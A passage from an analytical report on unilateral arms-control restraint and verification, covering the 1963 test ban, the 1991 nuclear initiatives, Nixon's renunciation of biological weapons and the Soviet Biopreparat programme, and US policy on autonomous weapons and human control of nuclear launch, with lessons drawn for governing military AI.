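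Kennedy's speech supports part of this explanation. He could announce the Moscow talks on 10 June only because Khrushchev had already agreed to them, so the test halt cannot have caused that decision. It could still have influenced Khrushchev's later acceptance of the partial ban, which the West had been offering for years. On 26 July he told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. The treaty was a day old and Khrushchev had reason to be gracious, so his praise is only modest evidence of that influence.

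In Bunn's account, both explanations can be partly right. He argues that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and limiting the cost of weapons, but that mistrust distorted how each interpreted the other's proposals. On this view, Khrushchev already wanted a treaty, and Kennedy's gesture made it easier for him to believe that the United States wanted one too. Nobody can measure how much the gesture added, because this is a single case and the missile crisis had occurred only eight months earlier.

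### The withdrawals of 1991

In August 1991 hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within days, but it left President George H. W. Bush and his advisers deeply worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) identifies this worry as a central motive for the nuclear restraint Bush then showed.

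Tactical warheads caused the most concern. These are weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea, such as nuclear artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. The Soviet Union had almost 22,000 of them in 1991, according to an unofficial estimate cited by Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*. Many were in republics that were breaking away from Moscow. In the early 1990s the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition coalition with an armed wing, tried and failed to seize nuclear weapons. One American official described the artillery shells as "a potential disaster waiting to happen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*.

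On 27 September 1991, Bush announced a set of unilateral nuclear measures on live television, because a treaty would have taken too long. He and Gorbachev had signed START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July, more than a decade after negotiations began. Bush said that the United States would carry out its measures whatever the Soviet Union did, but he listed steps that Moscow could take in return. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with pledges of his own. Bidgood and Revill list the two leaders' pledges, which became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

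| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range, on land | Destroy all ground-launched weapons | Destroy artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; store air defence warheads and destroy some |
| Tactical, at sea | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from the same kinds of forces; store them and destroy some |
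| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and put their weapons in storage |
| Long-range missiles | Take off alert those that START would retire; cancel two mobile missile programmes | Take 503 off alert; cancel a small mobile missile; stop adding to missiles on trains |
| Short-range missiles for bombers | Cancel a new model | Cancel a modified model |

Gorbachev also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests. He promised to cut Soviet long-range warheads, as START counted them, to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 the treaty allowed. His adviser Chernyaev recorded in his diary a plan to shrink the armed forces by 700,000 people over five years. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, did the same a day later.

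Some of the Soviet reply was less generous than it looked, because the 503 missiles included some that the military had already deactivated, according to a CIA memo reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*. The tactical pledges went much further. The CIA estimated that they would put almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads into central storage or destroy them, according to the Center for History and New Media's *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*. Its analysts noted that eliminating artillery shells and short-range missile warheads would remove most of the tactical weapons in the republics outside Russia, but they doubted that Gorbachev could carry out everything he had promised.

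Both governments had reasons to make these cuts anyway. The US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear Tomahawk missiles from surface ships, and the armed services largely agreed with Bush. Conventional weapons had become precise enough to replace short-range nuclear ones in many roles, and some NATO governments wanted the warheads out of their countries. According to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted a bolder plan to eliminate all tactical nuclear weapons at sea, but civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping a significant share of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The United States retired those warheads only after 2010.

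The Soviet military had begun bringing tactical warheads back from most of the republics before Bush spoke, and the new defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had suggested banning such weapons earlier in September. Money was also a consideration, and a Soviet official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. But Chernyaev recalled that many senior figures doubted the American offer and needed persuading. Moscow also considered giving up all its long-range bombers, until Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

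The Soviet government was therefore already willing to make cuts before Bush's announcement. The announcement gave Gorbachev a reason to act at once and helped him overcome officials who might have opposed cuts that the United States was not making too. The Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after his reply, leaving 3,429 long-range warheads outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Negotiators still working on a tactical weapons treaty at that point would have had to start again with several new governments.

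### What the lack of verification cost

Bush and Gorbachev made no arrangements for inspections or data exchanges. Gorbachev had offered to negotiate a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, which Sokov and Potter consider an overlooked part of his reply. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

The two sides then found that they disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would move certain warheads to "central storage". American officials took this to mean sites far from the bases where forces could use the weapons. Russian officials took it to mean any site run by the defence ministry department responsible for nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the general in charge of that department said Russia could put tactical weapons back on ships if necessary. The United States had left itself the same option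 by promising to keep such weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances", as the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* records.

Outsiders also could not count the reductions, because the pledges referred to shares of each stockpile and neither side published its starting total. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through the NATO-Russia consultation body, but they stopped in 1999 after the war in Kosovo. In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 per cent. If the unofficial estimate of 22,000 at the start was right, about 5,000 would have remained, including retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. Independent estimates put the number ready for use in that period at about 2,000.

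Without a treaty, Russia could also revise its commitment at will. Six months after reporting the 75 per cent cut, it called the pledges a gesture of goodwill and said they no longer bound it, but in 2018 its foreign ministry said they remained "fully relevant". Sokov and Potter think Russia kept dismantling warheads throughout and probably finished the promised reductions two or three years after disavowing the pledges. The United States had finished its own cuts in 2003, five years later than it first planned.

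Experts draw different conclusions from this record. When George W. Bush proposed cutting long-range weapons without formal negotiations, the Carnegie Endowment (2000) cited the record as a reason for caution, because those weapons threaten American territory directly. Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success. By their count, the two sides withdrew at least 25,000 tactical weapons and dismantled most of them, a deeper reduction than any treaty had achieved.

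The two judgements are compatible, because the value of verification depends on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. In 1991 the United States was giving up weapons it no longer needed, so it would have been little worse off if Moscow had kept some of its own. The lack of a count mattered more when relations worsened, because neither government could prove how much it had already done.

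### Reciprocity in the laboratory and in diplomatic records

Svenn Lindskold, an American social psychologist, tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment published in 1981, 24 women and 24 men each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent, which cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and in all of the last ten. After the tenth round, some players received a handwritten note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a note that promised cooperation outright because this would earn both players the most points, and the rest received no note.

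Both notes increased cooperation, but the outright promise worked better. The difference was clearest in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and players could easily have exploited that cooperation. This supports Osgood's rule that a government should act without waiting for a promise.

A second experiment had 96 players, again half of them women. In the middle ten rounds, the opponent either went on cooperating half the time or announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, retaliating occasionally. Some players chose before the opponent, some after and some at the same time. The results supported the prediction that players would cooperate more with the conciliatory opponent in all three arrangements, even when they chose second and could take advantage of a cooperative move they had already seen.

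Another experiment tested whether conciliation works better after toughness. The opponent first retaliated against players' penalties to different degrees, or not at all, and then made honest promises to cooperate. Players who had faced retaliation equal to their own penalties cooperated more at first than those who had faced five-point or 20-point penalties. The difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never punished players who exploited its promises. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally.

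The players in these experiments were individuals playing for points, with no allies, legislatures or generals to satisfy. Each could see exactly what the opponent had done in every round. Governments often lack that information, as in the argument over central storage. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to word an offer than about whether a rival state will accept it.

In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used event data, records of what governments did and said to each other, scored from hostile to cooperative. Each country acts towards two others, which gives six relationships to examine. For these, they tested statistically whether one government's behaviour depended on how the other had recently treated it, after allowing for the first government's own habits.

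They found that it does. Earlier studies had mostly examined only the two superpowers, and Goldstein and Freeman argued that leaving out China had distorted the results. With China included, each country's behaviour looked like a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. A change in relations between two of the countries did not always affect the third in the same way. Relations improved over the decades in what Goldstein and Freeman call a "two steps forward, one step back" pattern.

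If routine explains much of what governments do, a single gesture may make little difference, which supports Osgood's advice to keep making gestures for a considerable time. But governments also reciprocate hostile acts, and a president cannot use a forty-year average to predict whether a rival will reciprocate a particular offer.

### The Soviet test halt that Washington did not match

In 1985 Gorbachev tried something close to GRIT. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August and invited the United States to join. He renewed the halt several times without getting a matching step, and the United States carried out more than 20 tests in the roughly 19 months it lasted. Gorbachev ended the halt after another American test in February 1987.

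Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal. The Reagan administration wanted to test warheads for the new bombers and missiles it was building, and it was unwilling to limit its planned missile defence system, which some officials thought was Gorbachev's real target. The Soviet Union had largely finished its own modernisation, and some American officials believed that it had rushed through extra tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and were asking the United States to stop before it could catch up. His officials also remembered 1961 and, according to the diplomat Jack Matlock, were determined "never to be taken in again".

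It did not help that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July and made the announcement publicly the next day, which looked to Washington like propaganda. In 1991 Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before appearing on television. Bidgood and Revill can't say whether this courtesy, the two leaders' good relationship or the size of the American cuts mattered most.

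A government can easily give up something it no longer needs, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969. But its rival must be able to spare the same thing, or the rival will see the offer as an attempt to lock in an advantage. In 1991 both sides had tactical weapons that they no longer needed. By the end of 1962 both had completed large series of atmospheric tests, and in 1963 they could continue testing underground. In 1985 only the Soviet Union could stop testing at little loss.

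Visibility helped in 1963, because each side could detect an atmospheric test from abroad. It mattered less in 1991. Bush and Gorbachev announced their cuts publicly, but neither could watch the other's warheads go into storage or count how many remained. Good relations and low stakes made up for this at first.

Moscow had its own reasons to stop each time it matched an American step. Khrushchev wanted to spend less on weapons, and Gorbachev needed to save money and keep control of his warheads. Reagan had no comparable need in 1985. Russia had none in 2013 either, when President Obama proposed that both countries cut their long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration instead of a treaty. Moscow refused to consider lower limits unless the two sides also dealt with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

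## The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use disease to attack people, animals or crops. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union matched American nuclear restraint in 1963 and 1991, but not this step. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme, which became by far the largest in history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

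### What Nixon gave up

After 25 years of work, the US Army had a stockpile of seven biological agents, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Three could kill: two bacteria and one toxin, a poison made by a living organism. The other four were meant to make people too ill to fight. The Army kept bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

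Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxin weapons in February 1970. The government destroyed the weapons in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the terms of the renunciation in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Biological research could continue only for defensive purposes such as immunisation. This included studying offensive uses of germs where scientists needed to know what to defend against. Kissinger also told the CIA to keep watching other countries' biological programmes. The United States kept its chemical weapons to retaliate if another country used such weapons first.

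### Why Washington thought it could spare them

In October 1969 National Security Council staff summarised the government's review of biological weapons. A small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation in kind would come too late, because the United States would have to detect the attack and then wait for its own agents to make people ill. Weapons that only incapacitated people might help against a poorly prepared enemy that could not escalate, but they were a weak deterrent.

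The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a large attack, and the staff thought lethal germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They concluded that such germs had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

Biological weapons were also cheap, and the staff thought almost any industrial country could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who urged Kissinger to end the programme, argued that the United States had little to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

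Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme, published an article and a book on biological warfare soon after the Second World War. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that some former Soviet weapons scientists later called these publications the main reason Moscow strengthened its programme in the 1950s. According to Leitenberg, the Pentagon also carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. He finds early signs of almost every later Soviet line of research in the pre-1969 American programme.

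The review's staff admitted that intelligence on what other countries were doing was very limited, and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". They knew of no country that considered biological weapons important to its security, although the Soviet Union had been working on them since 1928.

### A treaty without inspections

In August 1969, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in 1971, and it and the United States then negotiated the final text. Leitenberg says they removed on-site verification from the British draft. A contributor to the online discussion *Lessons for AI governance from the Biological Weapons Convention* writes instead that Britain itself had considered verification technically impossible.

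The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials had less reason to insist on checks, because they thought the weapons were useless and had already decided to destroy their own.

Foreign instruments could detect the nuclear tests banned in 1963, but not what was growing in a fermenter inside a Soviet factory.

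### The growth of Biopreparat

The Soviet biological programme was struggling when Nixon made his announcement. For decades Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics held back Soviet biology. Some senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. The military considered ending the work, according to Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's scientists. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened these doubters.

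Two men helped revive the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the Soviet Union needed to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological programme, supported the idea from inside the General Staff.

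In 1971 a secret Soviet edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but answered to the Ministry of Defence. The Soviet Union already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements by fermentation, which provided convincing cover. Biopreparat worked alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all. They included at least seven or eight plants that could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

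By 1990 the Soviet programme had tested 13 agents along with ways to deliver them. Its bombers could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the United States, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. According to one review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the programme employed up to 65,000 people over its whole history from 1928.

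Outsiders had one striking clue in 1979, when a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores that drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it. Dozens of people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Western governments learned much more about the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. In March 1990, the American and British governments asked Moscow to end it, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

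In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the convention and promised to close it. Russia agreed that September to let American and British experts into its military biological laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996. Western aid helped convert many of the other facilities to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and under Vladimir Putin, Russia again said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

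### Why Moscow cheated

One explanation is that Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to claim that the American germ programme had continued in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the deception until early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year.

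The messages therefore reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (reported in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that he did not think the deception had affected the decision to violate the convention. The two judgements are compatible, since false reports could have increased anthrax production in a programme that Moscow was going to expand anyway.

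Leitenberg based his view on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. The Central Committee papers he used contain no mention of the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so provide little evidence of what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

Zilinskas argues that senior Soviet intelligence officials probably knew the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme, but may not have told decision-makers. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for weapons. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons, though some of them doubted it.

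Soviet suspicion also predated the deception about Nixon's decision. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst who examined the affair in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), found a reference in Soviet archives to a secret decree of August 1967. The decree called for chemical and biological preparations to match what Soviet leaders saw as a successful American programme.

Zilinskas gives more weight to other motives. Scientists knew that promising a weapon would attract far more money than promising a medicine. Generals habitually copied new American technology, and they worried about wars with both the United States and China. A secret weapon could surprise an enemy that had prepared no defence. Brezhnev may also have wanted to reassure colleagues who disliked his policy of improving relations with the West. In 1971 he reportedly told the Politburo that "massive military programs" would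 continue while the Soviet Union took Western credit and technology.

Moscow could cheat with little chance of being caught, so it might have done so even without the false American messages.

### Whether the United States lost by it

Critics can fairly say that Moscow exploited unverified restraint. It had nearly two decades to develop weapons its main rival had given up, under a treaty that made such development seem less likely. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack on their people, livestock or crops. He also describes uses that the American review had largely dismissed, such as sickening the defenders of a port or airfield so that Soviet troops could capture it intact.

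But an American germ arsenal would not have protected those ports. Vaccines, masks and better detection would have helped, and Nixon's policy allowed all three. The Soviet programme had grown alongside the American one for decades, so keeping the arsenal probably would not have stopped it. Ovchinnikov's warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs would have been more persuasive if the Pentagon had still been making germ weapons.

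The Soviet Union also gained less than the size of its programme suggests. A weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and Soviet leaders could not reveal theirs without admitting that they had broken the treaty. Despite the money spent on genetic engineering, the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains.

The American review came before scientists developed genetic engineering in the early 1970s. If the new techniques had quickly produced reliable and controllable weapons, the judgement that germs were useless as weapons might have looked reckless. Defensive research gave the United States some protection against such a surprise.

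The United States would have had little leverage if it had tried to trade its arsenal for inspections, because it considered the weapons useless and the Soviet Union had resisted inspectors on its territory even in exchange for a full nuclear test ban. The greater mistake was to treat a Soviet signature as evidence of Soviet disarmament. The United States could have destroyed its own weapons and still spent more on finding out whether the Soviet Union had done the same.

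Supporters of Nixon's decision also credit it with strengthening the norm against biological weapons. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the National Defense University, calls the convention "normatively powerful" but notes that it still has no standing verification system. The norm did not stop the Soviet Union or Iraq, both of which had signed the convention, from building biological weapons. It did let Washington and London confront Gorbachev with a broken legal promise in 1990, and Yeltsin's admission two years later shows that the promise carried some weight. Nobody can know how many governments might have built biological weapons without the norm.

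If the 1969 review was right, the United States gave up weapons it would not have used, saved the cost of maintaining them and stopped producing research that others could copy. It kept these benefits even after the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The decision resembles the choice in a race where each extra racer adds so much danger that caution is better whatever the rival does.

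### What germ laboratories and computing have in common

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why some technologies with both civilian and military uses are harder to control than others. They look at how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, and an inspector who visits the factory may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

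Much of computing presents the same problem. A small team in an ordinary office can write software for breaking into a rival's networks, using the same tools as people who defend networks. A government that promises not to write such software will find it hard to prove that it has kept its word.

In August 1972, the United States showed Soviet officials around former germ warfare buildings that it was turning into cancer laboratories. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. The tour could not show whether the work had moved to universities and private companies, as the Soviets suspected. A government that closed a military AI project would face a similar suspicion that its contractors were continuing the work.

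Biopreparat also shows that a hidden programme can be large. Dozens of facilities avoided full exposure because they looked like the civilian industry around them, and the programme's size stayed hidden until defectors revealed it.

The large chip clusters that train frontier AI are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need a lot of power and cooling. But a cluster's location does not reveal whether it is running commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programmes. Monitoring its work could expose how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power.

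The larger difference is that Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were nearly worthless to the United States, while few governments think that about advanced AI. The advisers could therefore accept the risk that Moscow would keep its germ weapons. Nixon's reasoning applies more readily to particular uses of AI that a military already considers unreliable or dangerous to itself.

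## American limits on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear launch

The United States has published limits on weapons that choose their own targets and on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Both uses of computing could endanger its own people, so commanders have practical reasons to want limits. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries, which can track and fire at incoming missiles with little human input, mistakenly shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Nixon gave up germ weapons altogether, but the Pentagon's policy on autonomy still allows it to build autonomous weapons.

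### What the Pentagon directive requires

In November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, the first American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular tank is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself.

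An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, calls this definition the most significant clarification in the new text in *NOTEWORTHY*. The term had caused considerable confusion. The definition does not settle whether a swarm of drones sent after a tank formation may hunt the tanks one by one if they scatter before the drones arrive, a hypothetical case from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

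The central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time or area.

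Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon. They check that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

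In a second review, before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief. The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon worked in realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures, that its operators are properly trained, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

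### What the directive does not ban

The directive bans no type of weapon outright. A weapon that selects people as targets on its own needs senior approval, but the officials are free to give it. Four groups of weapons skip the senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people;
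- supervised weapons that defend crewless ships and vehicles, again by targeting objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Scharre explains that the 2012 text required people to be at the same site as a supervised defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The Navy can now put such a weapon on a crewless ship without special approval.

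The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so a program that chose which networks to attack would not need this review. It also excludes systems that are not themselves weapons, including much of the software that finds targets and recommends them to officers. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

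The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre describes this as an escape clause. In the 2012 version, the approving officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four officials can request one. The waiver applies only to the review, so the weapon's developers must still follow the rules on human judgement and testing. A legislative provision recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defence secretary to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days. A foreign government would learn nothing from that notice unless a committee made it public.

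### Why the Pentagon published it

Scharre describes the directive as mainly guidance for the Pentagon's own offices. Weapons developers needed to know what they could build and whom to ask, and the 2012 text had not even made clear how to start a review. A classified memo could have told them that, but by publishing the rules the Pentagon also addressed allies, critics and rivals. In 2023 the Department of Defense linked the update to its commitment to being a "transparent global leader" in responsible policy on military AI. By then the phrase about appropriate human judgement was central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant.

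The Pentagon publishes its rules for reviewing autonomous weapons, but not how officials apply them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about the new review process that the Pentagon would not answer in detail. A Chinese or Russian analyst can therefore study the whole procedure without learning whether any weapon has failed a review.

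### The Political Declaration

Three weeks after revising the directive, the United States took similar principles abroad. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It issued the final text that November, with ten measures. Governments that endorse the declaration agree to:

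- conduct legal reviews of military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses;
- reduce unintended bias, and train personnel not to trust a system's output too readily;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its working life;
- keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

The declaration is not legally binding, has no inspectors and does not require governments to report what they have done. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Russia and China had not. Many endorsers were already American allies, so the declaration did more to align friendly militaries than to restrain rival ones.

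China was absent, but it did support a separate, vaguer call to action from the Hague summit in February 2023. It declined to join the follow-up document in Seoul the next year. In 2018 it had told UN delegates that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition of such weapons was very narrow, covering only those that nobody could switch off once they had started.

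### Where both documents stand in late 2026

The Trump administration has moved away from the approach behind both documents. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Pentagon AI memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. The memo left the directive in place but made rapid adoption of AI the priority. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memo also called for AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

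Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but current AI was not reliable enough to run them. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to label the company a "supply chain risk". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was therefore about who would set future limits.

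On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told him to review it every year. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them, but it gives a rival less reason to expect any particular limit to last.

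Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the haste. He wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by expelling American forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. His case for restraint does not depend on what Russia or China does, because the accidents would hurt the United States either way.

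Hegseth has meanwhile pressed ahead with crewless weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it. Just Security judged in July that the United States had not authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, but noted that the Pentagon had never directly said so.

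The United States does not appear to have withdrawn from the Political Declaration, but it has shown little interest in building on it. At the next summit in the Hague series, held in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a new set of principles on military AI, Reuters reported. The United States and China declined to sign.

### The pledge on nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Supporters of human control often cite his decision. An automated system might have passed the warning on as real, and Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

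A country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want an automated system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one called Perimeter, although it is generally believed to have left the final step to a human crew in a bunker. A promise to keep humans in charge could therefore constrain a state that doubts it could survive a first strike.

The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration contained such a promise, but the final text left it out. The pledge has instead developed through a series of separate statements.

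| Date | Who | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
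| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to an American official | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI |

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States pledged to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain had already made a similar pledge in a policy paper on defence AI, and the United States, Britain and France had made one together in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The joint paper described human control as long-standing policy, so the American pledge did not change how the United States controlled its weapons. In its defence law for 2025, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to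 carry out a president's nuclear order. The pledge now has a basis in law as well as in one administration's review.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' published accounts, they agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. This was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement.

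The Lima statement is narrower than the Nuclear Posture Review because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Review also covers actions that inform the president's decision, which would include judging whether a warning is real. A leader could comply with the Lima statement while relying on an AI system that had wrongly reported an attack, with no officer like Petrov to question the report.

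Neither government announced a way to check the pledge, and it is hard to imagine one that both would accept. An inspector would need to examine the software and procedures that link leaders to their nuclear forces, which are among any state's best-kept secrets. Such an inspection would be an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because what it revealed could help an enemy block a launch order.

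### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

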